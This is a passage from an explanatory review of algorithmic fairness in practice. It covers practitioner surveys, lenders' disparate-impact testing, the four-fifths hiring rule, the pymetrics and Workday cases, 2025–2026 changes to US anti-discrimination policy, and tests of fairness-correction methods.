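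The same confusion appears in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 2024 interviews with 22 employees of a South American software company. Some of them described checking for bias with accuracy, precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate), though one warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. Only four of the 22 were professional testers, because data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing. The two studies share an author and the second covers a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

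Public health researchers check for bias somewhat more. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 73 people working in the Netherlands. About two-thirds used sensitivity analysis to look for bias and 53% analysed demographic variables, but only 14% used fairness metrics. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate their good habits, so the true share using fairness metrics is probably below 14%.

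These studies don't establish a trend, because their questions and respondents differed. In the 2019 survey, Holstein and colleagues asked roughly 70 respondents about fairness metrics, and about 16 said their team had them. The later figures are no higher, but they come from other countries and other kinds of work.

In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) classified 95 studies and found that most focused on algorithms and group fairness, with little input from industry. Few methods were close to ready for commercial use. They searched only for papers that mention both software and fairness, so they may have missed relevant work in other fields.

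### Data on protected characteristics

Nearly every group fairness measure requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many teams don't have that information. American schools, for example, often forbid companies to collect pupils' race or sex. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of the respondents who were asked said that tools for auditing without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

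One hiring team built a tool that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Errors in such guesses can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants in one group and 10% in another group of the same size, and the tool assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 26% and 14%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

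Other teams had demographic figures only for whole schools or regions. The less mixed a school is, the more precisely a team can estimate the error rate for its largest group. If marking software wrongly fails 30 of the 100 pupils in a school where 60 belong to group A and 40 to group B, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50% for group A and from 0% to 75% for group B. If it wrongly fails 30 pupils in a school with 95 from group A and five from group B, the rate for group A must be between 26% and 32%. These ranges assume that the pupils using the software resemble the school as a whole, but one interviewee pointed out that a school might use a product only for its gifted or remedial pupils.

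Better theory would help establish how large a disparity could be when records are incomplete, but it can't supply the missing records. Researchers have proposed encryption that would let auditors use demographic data without anyone else seeing it. Interviewees replied that much of the difficulty would be persuading people to trust the encryption.

Training data can leave out groups of people, which is a separate problem from missing labels. A participant in Ecuador told Boufaied and colleagues that a model trained on American data kept failing to recognise Black Ecuadorians. Her company had to assemble and label its own data, and would have had to do so whichever definition of fairness it used.

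### Help choosing a metric

Choosing a metric is hardest where no law or convention suggests one. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 interviews with 11 people who build recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or job advertisements each user sees. The participants worked at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year.

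These practitioners mostly invented their own metrics. They started from intuition or metrics from earlier projects, and a typical project ended with more than five new ones. One said that even when he knew of relevant research, he had to work out a formula himself because the problem was specific to his product. A recommender system has to be fair both to the people who sell or post things and to those who see them, and helping one group may harm the other.

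Some of the difficulty comes from the number of groups, and one participant had thousands to consider. With 2,000 groups, there are nearly two million pairs to compare. If an auditor instead compares each group with the overall average, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about 100 groups will look unfairly treated even if none is. Statistical theory can reduce the false alarms, and work on which disparities matter most could help a team decide where to look first.

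Much of what practitioners still need is knowledge that already exists. Half of the participants had trouble reusing their own company's metrics because nobody had recorded what they were for. Those who equated fairness with accuracy needed an introduction to the subject. Practitioners rarely mention difficulty with the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates, which theorists have studied since 2016, perhaps because few of them get far enough to encounter it.

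### Time and authority

All 11 recommender specialists spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Most were neutral about having more time for it, and one said he understood why his employer put other metrics first. Their companies all had dedicated fairness teams, but most participants could decide whether to act on those teams' advice. They usually followed advice to remove one feature from a model, but advice that required a lot of work led to "another broader discussion".

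In interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, only one person named lack of time as a challenge in applying fairness, yet 16 left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines. People may not report constraints they see as a normal part of the job, so a count of reported challenges can understate those constraints.

Technical knowledge alone can achieve little. The participant with the most sophisticated methods, a data science manager, measured demographic parity, equalized odds, calibration and individual fairness, and used software to display the trade-offs between these measures and accuracy. But the manager said that teams would give fairness a low priority unless someone had made it an explicit requirement of the product.

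The Dutch survey had similar results. Of those who answered, 84% would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for fairness, but 72% had done little or nothing to reduce bias. About half said their organisation had no training programme on the subject.

A better definition of fairness would not give practitioners more time or a sympathetic manager, but measuring a problem can help give them the authority to act on it. Some of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed wanted figures mainly to convince coworkers that a problem existed, and one said that a hundred more examples of a fault would make it much easier to get it fixed.

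### Tools that fit the work

Companies and public institutions have packaged fairness metrics and corrections into free software called fairness toolkits. Two of the best known are Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied what difference these toolkits make. They gave 30 practitioners a model development task and asked them to describe how they would approach it. Those who had never used a toolkit then took a tutorial on one and did a second task, so the researchers could compare their approach before and after the tutorial.

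The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. They did not lead participants to think more about other harms, such as invasions of privacy, or about whether the system should be built at all. They could also encourage a checkbox culture, in which people run the metrics without considering what the metrics leave out. Training, personal background and employer incentives also influenced how people used the same software.

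The increase in use is less impressive than it sounds, since people who have just had a lesson on a tool are likely to mention it in the next exercise. Still, a routine check would be an improvement for the many practitioners who do no fairness evaluation. The danger is greater when practitioners stop investigating after a good result. For instance, a toolkit that used cost as the outcome could have rated the health algorithm as well calibrated.

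Balayn and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which practitioners inappropriately redefined their task to suit the toolkit. This happens partly because toolkits start late in the development process. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, point out that the main toolkits focus on developing the model and do little to help people decide on the system's requirements.

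Most of these needs call for better engineering. A recommender specialist told Yan and colleagues that it would be "a disaster" if a correction from the research literature made a live system perform much worse, and he needs a safe way to test such corrections. Theory could still improve the first screen of a toolkit. Before calculating anything, the software could ask users what the recorded outcome stands in for and who might be missing from the records.

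### Problems found before and after modelling

Teams often learn about unfairness from their customers. One engineer said you find out when "someone raises hell online". In the 2019 survey, about half of the respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams found serious problems only after releasing a product, despite testing it with users.

The recommender teams had specialists who could have looked at the models earlier, but they usually arrived after a model had gone live and sometimes commented on designs the team had already changed. Several participants wanted the specialists to join sooner. Legal teams were involved from the start because they had to approve the use of data.

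Many faults are present before anyone trains a model. When Boufaied and colleagues asked about the early stages of projects, people raised only concerns about data, such as wrong labels or too few examples of some groups. In the Dutch survey, 58% said their projects defined fairness minimally or not at all at the design stage. Existing theory about choosing a recorded outcome is useful at this point.

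Other faults appear only once a system is in use. A recommender changes what people see, then learns from how they react. Past records can't fully test such a system, because they don't contain reactions to recommendations it hasn't made yet. Modeling this feedback can help practitioners decide what to monitor, but they still have to keep monitoring, and 81% of the Dutch respondents did little or none.

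### Why the definitions fit language models poorly

The standard definitions assume that a system makes one kind of decision about identifiable people, and most also need a recorded outcome. A lender can calculate a false negative rate because it knows which applicants it refused and can try to estimate which would have repaid. A general-purpose language model may draft a reference, explain a diagnosis and write a story about a surgeon. None of these tasks flags or selects anyone, and no later event shows whether the story was right or wrong.

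It is also unclear whose treatment to compare. A reference letter can be unfair to the person it describes, even if the user who asked for it is satisfied. Stories in which the surgeon is always a man may be unfair to women in general. This second kind of harm is called representational, while allocative harms concern who gets a loan, a job or some other limited good. Holstein and colleagues found that teams working on search, captions and chatbots often could not find metrics in the research literature that suited their products, because so much of it dealt with allocation.

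Practitioners can adapt demographic parity to stories by counting how many surgeons are women, but someone must then choose the right share, such as half, the share among surgeons today, or the share in the country where the story is set. A search team faced this choice when the query "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men. Many users said they would see a correction as manipulation because they expected the results to show society as it is.

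Fairness becomes harder to test as a model's uses and users multiply. Testing 20 uses of a model for 50 groups in ten languages requires 10,000 comparisons, and the result of each could change with the wording of the request. According to Yan and colleagues, Jacy Reese Anthis and others argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025) that a technology used by so many people in so many settings cannot be made fair for every setting and every group. This argument differs from the impossibility theorems about risk scores, which concern a single set of predictions.

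So far, a collection of narrower tests has replaced the standard definitions. A developer in the study by Boufaied and colleagues sent a chatbot the same query on behalf of Christians and Muslims and called it fair when the results were equal. Like the experiments with names on résumés, this test needs no recorded outcome. But equal answers are not always fair. For example, a Christian and a Muslim who ask what they may eat during a fast should get different replies. The same developer reworded queries many times and kept the versions that made the chatbot least sensitive to religion. This is a sensible way to write a product's built-in instructions, but it doesn't test the product well because users will choose their own words.

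Developers can also use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. It can reveal a fault, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. A chatbot maker told Holstein and colleagues that simulated conversations would help identify risky patterns. Such simulations might come closer to estimating how often faults occur if the simulated users behaved like real ones.

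Emma Harvey, who worked on the recommender study, and others have examined what practitioners need when they measure representational harms from language models. As another approach, they propose building measurement tools from parts that each team can modify for its own product. Yan and colleagues note that it is unclear how much teams can modify a tool before it no longer provides a common standard.

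The older definitions become useful again once an organisation gives a language model a specific job. If an employer uses one to rank applicants, anyone with access to records of who was selected, and perhaps of how they later performed, can compare selection rates or error rates between groups. The comparison covers only that employer's use of the model, so a good result would not carry over to a hospital that used the same model to summarise patients' notes.

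### What practitioners want and what decision subjects are owed

These studies mostly cover people who build models. They include few of the caseworkers, judges and clinicians who act on scores, and did not set out to interview the people being scored. They are good evidence about what stops a team from measuring fairness, but much weaker evidence about which definition is right.

A team can get everything it wants and still treat people badly. Several participants in the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues worked on fairness only if a client required it. One said his project had involved no trade-off with fairness because fairness was not a requirement. A borrower wrongly rejected by a model has the same complaint whether or not the lender mentioned fairness in its contract with the developer.

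Asking users doesn't settle what people are owed either. The people who disliked the idea of corrected image results were searchers, but the women and members of minorities whom the results left out may have had the strongest complaint. The Dutch researchers' most popular priority was that recommendations should not be worse for any income group, followed by making them equal across groups. These priorities are hard to tell apart, so their ranking offers little guidance on what patients should get. Studies that ask the affected people to help choose a definition are better placed to find out what they are owed.

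The recommender specialists described their legal teams as clear and direct, and one said that when a lawyer refused something, "it is a clear 'no'". They weighed advice on fairness against other work, and wanted it to be as definite as the legal advice. A firm rule would protect people subject to algorithmic decisions when a team lacked time or interest, provided that it measured something that matters to those people. Anti-discrimination law already imposes rules of this kind on lenders and employers.

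## What lenders and employers measure under anti-discrimination law

American law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer had required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, although neither had much to do with job performance. It lost even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

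A firm that keeps race out of its model to avoid disparate treatment still needs to know people's race to check for disparate impact. Lenders and employers have handled this problem differently, partly because different agencies oversee them.

### How lenders test their models

Lenders have run fairness programmes for decades, but outsiders knew little about them until *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reported on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a lender subject to fair lending law described a dedicated fairness team. By contrast, nearly half of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed reported little or no evaluation of fairness.

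Lenders often start by rating their models by risk, and they examine models that decide who gets a loan, or at what price, more closely than those with less direct effect on customers. Staff then exclude protected characteristics from the inputs, look for variables that correlate closely with one of those characteristics, and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator described lists that mark variables green if modellers may use them, yellow if they need more analysis and red if they are prohibited.

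The riskiest models also go through a disparate impact test. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, whose average credit scores are 700 and 670. Interviewees named three measures:

- The adverse impact ratio divides one approval rate by the other, which gives 60/80 = 0.75.
- The marginal effect, in its simplest form, is the difference between the approval rates, here 20 percentage points.
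- The standardised mean difference divides the gap in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If that is 100 points, the result is 0.3.

Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Such estimates can distort the measured disparity, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, indicated in a white paper that lenders could use them.

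Lenders have no comparable method for most other characteristics. One engineer said that tests mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects several other characteristics. Firms had little interest in testing for the rest, the engineer said, because regulators were satisfied.

### The criteria lenders use and those they ignore

Lenders rarely use the academic names, but their checks correspond to criteria in the research literature:

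| What lenders do | Closest academic criterion |
|---|---|
| Exclude protected characteristics and obvious proxies | Fairness through unawareness, which requires only that the model not use the characteristic |
| Compare approval rates | Demographic parity, with some tolerance |
| Compare average scores | Demographic parity applied to scores |
| Compare predicted default rates with each group's past default rates | Base rate tracking |

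A lawyer for one bank said it considered a model low-risk if the model predicted disparities no larger than the historical ones. For example, if 12% of one group and 6% of another had defaulted in the past, a model that predicted those rates would pass. The bank treated the match between predicted and past rates as a business justification for approving fewer people in the first group.

Like base rate tracking, this check compares only group averages, so calibration within groups would be stricter. The bank also uses the recorded defaults without adjusting for any that result from discrimination elsewhere.

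None of these checks compares error rates, so they don't test for equalized odds or equal opportunity, which dominate much of the academic debate. One obstacle to comparing error rates is that a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lenders also don't test for individual fairness or counterfactual fairness.

In effect, the law has led lenders to start from demographic parity and depart from it for business reasons. This avoids the main objection to strict demographic parity, which is that it forces lenders to ignore real differences in repayment. But the outcome then depends on how good the business reason has to be.

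### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a disparity is supposed to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. Several considered this outdated for complex models. A few firms instead built thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

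The result depends heavily on how much performance the lender will give up. One vendor described modellers comparing models by their KS statistic, the largest difference between the true and false positive rates at any threshold. The KS figures below are the vendor's, and the impact ratios are hypothetical.

| Model | KS | Loss of performance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | None | 0.72 |
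| Alternative 1 | 0.49 | 2% | 0.79 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.48 | 4% | 0.83 |
| Alternative 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.90 |

A lender that accepts no loss keeps the original model, one that accepts a 2% loss can use alternative 1, and one that accepts a 5% loss can use alternative 2. According to the vendor, some modellers rejected anything below 0.50, even though lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. The vendor asked why a loss too small to affect the bank's safety should matter when the purpose was to reduce discrimination.

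No regulator had set a figure, and interviewees said their companies had few firm rules. Fair lending staff advise, and executives decide whether an alternative's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One engineer had rarely seen two institutions do the work the same way. One lawyer's firm, among the more cautious, often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data because it was unsure what it would change based on the results.

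### Why examiners mattered

Black and colleagues think these programmes exist mainly because of supervision. Bank regulators can send examiners to inspect a lender's practices without a complaint, whereas the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, almost always waits for one. A bank lawyer said their firm documented its searches for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of a lawsuit.

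The interviews are good evidence of what motivated the firms, since people in different roles agreed and had little reason to understate their employers' goodwill. They are weaker evidence that supervision reduced disparities, which they did not measure. One engineer said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search that would satisfy the regulator, which is different from wanting to find a better model. Much of the work consisted of writing memos to justify disparities the firm had decided to keep. The sample also left out smaller lenders and state regulators.

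### The four-fifths rule

In hiring, the standard measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign of adverse impact.

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, suppose that being flagged means being selected for a job and that having the outcome means being able to do it well. The algorithm selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B:

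impact ratio = 30/50 = 0.6

This is well below 0.8. To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, the employer would have to select 400 people from group B instead of 300.

The algorithm fails even though it satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity. A tool that scored people at random would pass on average, and Narayanan criticizes bias audits for this reason.

A low ratio can also be a coincidence when few people apply. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore also require statistical significance, following EEOC guidance. For selection rates s_A and s_B, numbers of applicants n_A and n_B, and an overall selection rate p:

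z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The difference in selection rates is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. If 500 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 300 of 1,000 in the other are selected, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.6 and z is 9.1, so chance is an implausible explanation. If five of ten and three of ten are selected, the ratio is still 0.6 but z is only 0.9.

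Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make an employer liable. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt.

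### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary that includes selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so its effect depends on whether applicants, journalists and regulators can see the figures.

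Employers often publish no audit. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them. Researchers call the problem null compliance. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Employers with good results may also be more likely to publish their audits, so published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

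A published audit can mislead too. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of the data. The following figures show what merging can hide:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
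| Both jobs merged | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths test on its own, but the selection rates are equal when the data are merged. Another person's better chance at the warehouse doesn't help an applicant for the finance job.

### Disparities by race and role

Bommasani and colleagues found that merging hid disparities in real data as well. They obtained 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by the vendor pymetrics to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in its database, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

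Across the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90, which passes comfortably and agrees with the vendor's earlier analysis. The researchers then tested each position separately, as federal guidelines require. With hundreds of positions, some would fail by chance, so they used a statistical correction that limits false alarms. The table shows the share of positions that still had adverse impact after this correction, with the number tested in brackets.

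| Occupation | Against Black applicants | Against Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 16.7% (48) | 11.5% (61) |
| Management | 14.7% (34) | 0% (36) |
| Business and finance | 13.9% (115) | 7.1% (140) |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% (41) | 4.7% (43) |
| Sales | 3.1% (64) | 1.5% (68) |
| All positions | 10.6% (772) | 5.3% (883) |

Some of these rows are based on few positions, such as the 14.7% for management, which is five jobs out of 34. But the overall pattern is clear. The failing jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group for each job, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so the disparities did not balance out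 between groups.

This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before use and the games contain no names, schools or other obvious signs of race. The study does not establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, and they couldn't tell whether an equally good model with a smaller gap was available. They also knew the race of only about 40% of applicants, which they think makes their figures too low, partly because they could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

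They also found that the models tended to reject the same people repeatedly, another harm that no impact ratio measures. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce if each decision were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. An impact ratio counts applications, so it is the same whether rejections are spread across many people or fall repeatedly on a few.

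### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software also depends on whether a vendor's tools are examined together or job by job. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening features and was rejected for all of them. He and other applicants allege discrimination by race, age and disability, and they added a claim of sex discrimination in 2026.

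The court has not decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) summarises its rulings. Applicants can sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only over what its own AI does, not over criteria an employer chose. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

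On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to reject a wider class action that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the group. The judge will hear the request for a class action on 9 March 2027.

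The pymetrics data partly support Workday's argument, because disparities varied greatly between jobs. But that variation also makes data for each job more important, and the applicants can't easily get it. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records because the records belong to the employers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order's results differ between credit and employment because the statutes differ.

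Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removed the test and stated that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB reasons that the Act contains no language about effects and that the old rule relied only on congressional committee reports. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

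The rule does not settle whether the Act covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, but Black and colleagues say that courts have consistently found that it does. Mortgage lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 as covering it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) therefore predicts that the rule will most affect products such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans, and notes that state laws are unchanged.

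For employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency can't remove it. The government has instead adopted a much narrower reading of the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Under the opinion, disparate impact should be used only to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. An employer would need only a rational business reason for a practice, and tests and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. An impact ratio of 0.6 would then rarely lead to liability.

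Courts do not have to accept the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the employment agencies object that it relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, so it does not affect the largest part of the Workday case.

In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting workforce reports, including the annual figures that larger private employers file on the demographics of their staff. It also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

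### Reasons to keep measuring

Firms still have legal reasons to measure disparities. Applicants can bring their own lawsuits, states can enforce their own laws, and a later administration could reverse the federal policy. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that withdrawing the guidelines does not remove the liability they describe. Disparity statistics can also help prove intentional discrimination, which remains illegal under any interpretation of the law. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts this use.

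But these reasons are probably weaker than the threat of federal examinations was. If the lenders' staff did worry more about examiners than about lawsuits, as they said, ending federal examinations for disparate impact will reduce testing even where lenders are still liable for it. The effect should be smallest for mortgages and largest for products outside the Fair Housing Act. A firm may even see testing as risky, since a record of a disparity could help someone who sues. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk.

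### The risk of correcting a disparity

A firm that measures a disparity and corrects it can be accused of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven feared a disparate-impact lawsuit because white firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam, so it threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have been liable.

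This makes many of the fixes proposed in research risky. The employer in the two-group example could raise its impact ratio to 0.8 by lowering the required score for group B alone, but that would treat applicants differently because of their group. Setting separate thresholds to equalise error rates has the same problem. Lenders' staff told Black and colleagues that most of the industry avoids using protected characteristics at any stage of building a model, even where using them would reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues think this reading of the law is too cautious.

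Many lenders go further and keep the people who build models away from data on race and from the test results. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another firm gave modellers a tool that estimated bias automatically, but limited how often they could run it, in case they worked out applicants' race from repeated results. Some interviewees had found a compromise. Software generates many models without using race, and the firm uses race only to measure disparities and choose among the finished models. One firm's lawyers approved this method.

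The current federal position, set out in an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, is that a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this could apply to a firm that chooses, from two models that perform equally well, the one with the smaller racial gap. Yet under the same opinion, refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact may be evidence of discrimination, so a firm could face a claim whichever model it chose.

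The government has also withdrawn two protections for firms that openly consider group membership. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defence (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). The new Regulation B bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. Changes that apply to every applicant, such as dropping a test that does not predict performance or accepting rent payments as evidence of creditworthiness, carry less legal risk, especially if the firm can show that they also improve its predictions.

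## What happened when fairness methods were tested

Since 2016, researchers have published hundreds of papers on ways to make an algorithm meet a formal fairness criterion. Most tests of these methods use past records to measure how closely the algorithm meets the criterion and how much accuracy it loses. Few tests examine a corrected algorithm in use, when people act on its output, and two recent ones had discouraging results.

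### Three places to intervene

A designer can try to correct a disparity before, during or after training:

- Pre-processing changes the training data. The designer might give some past cases more weight than others, or alter the inputs so that they no longer correlate with race.
- In-processing changes the training itself. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors, and the designer adds a limit on the gaps between groups.
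- Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and sets a different threshold for each group.

Post-processing is the simplest method, and it works with any model that produces scores. But the organisation must know each person's group when it makes a decision. Many don't, and American employers and lenders that used this information would risk a disparate treatment claim.

A separate threshold for each group is enough to equalise one error rate, but exact equalized odds is harder because both error rates have to match. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, a model finds 80% of the people with the outcome in group A but only 70% in group B. To equalise the rates at group B's level, the designer has to make decisions about group A less accurate. One way is to ignore the scores of one in seven people in group A, chosen at random, and flag a random tenth of those people. Group A's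 false positive rate stays at 10%, and the share of people with the outcome who are found falls to 70%.

### Thresholds against more elaborate methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested many researchers' assumption that methods as simple as group thresholds must be inferior to more elaborate ones. They evaluated 11,000 models on six datasets, the largest covering 2.3 million people. Their main tests used 2018 American census survey data to predict income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and changes of address. They compared the four largest racial groups.

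In one study, researchers combined four ordinary types of model with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods, which gave 20 combinations, including the ordinary models alone. For each test, they trained every combination with 50 different settings.

Earlier comparisons had often been misleading. Suppose one method is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap in error rates, while group thresholds applied to another model give 79% accuracy with no gap. The first method may look better only because it allows a gap, or because its underlying scores were better. Cruz and Hardt therefore removed the fairness constraint from every model by choosing whichever group thresholds made it most accurate, a step they call unprocessing. They used this to find the model with the best underlying scores, then applied group thresholds to that model at every permitted gap from zero upwards.

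These thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every level of tolerance, within the margin of error. The pre-processing methods did poorly, and one achieved small gaps only with a steep loss of accuracy. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

In three of the five census tasks, a model trained with one of the elaborate fairness methods produced the best underlying scores. Its advantage was better prediction, though, and setting a separate threshold for each group could then produce any trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates that the other methods offered.

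Hardt had a stake in the result because he had helped invent the threshold method in 2016, but Cruz had helped create one of its competitors. They published their code. The result is best supported where a model predicts almost as well as the data allow, because a 2016 theorem shows that thresholds are then close to the best possible method. Cruz and Hardt did not test the methods on images or text.

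Cruz and Hardt's comparison also measured accuracy against the recorded outcome. A method that changes the data because the records are biased would score lower for disagreeing with those records, even if its decisions were better. Researchers are still working on corrections to the data, including a causal approach in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025). Cruz and Hardt say their work does not help settle whether anyone should equalise error rates.

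### Old and small test data

Cruz and Hardt deliberately left out two of the field's most popular test datasets, including COMPAS. Besides the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein found in COMPAS, they cite reviews by Bao, Fabris and their colleagues that identified measurement biases and label leakage, which means the inputs reveal part of the answer.

The other was German Credit, which describes 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975. Its compilers coded the data in a way that makes it impossible to recover each person's sex, so a test of fairness between men and women on it means little.

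The dataset's small size is also a problem. Suppose a researcher sets aside 200 of the 1,000 people for testing, and 20 of them belong to the smaller group and have the outcome. If the model misses 30% of those 20, the margin of error for that rate is about 20 percentage points either way. If a method then appears to narrow the gap between the groups by 5 points, the change may be due to chance.

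A third standard dataset, Adult, has about 49,000 rows and concerns income. The census data that Cruz and Hardt used include a larger, more recent replacement for it. Large samples reduce the role of chance, but these tasks only stand in for real decisions, because the predictions, such as commuting time, had no effect on the people surveyed.

### Accuracy lost in public programmes

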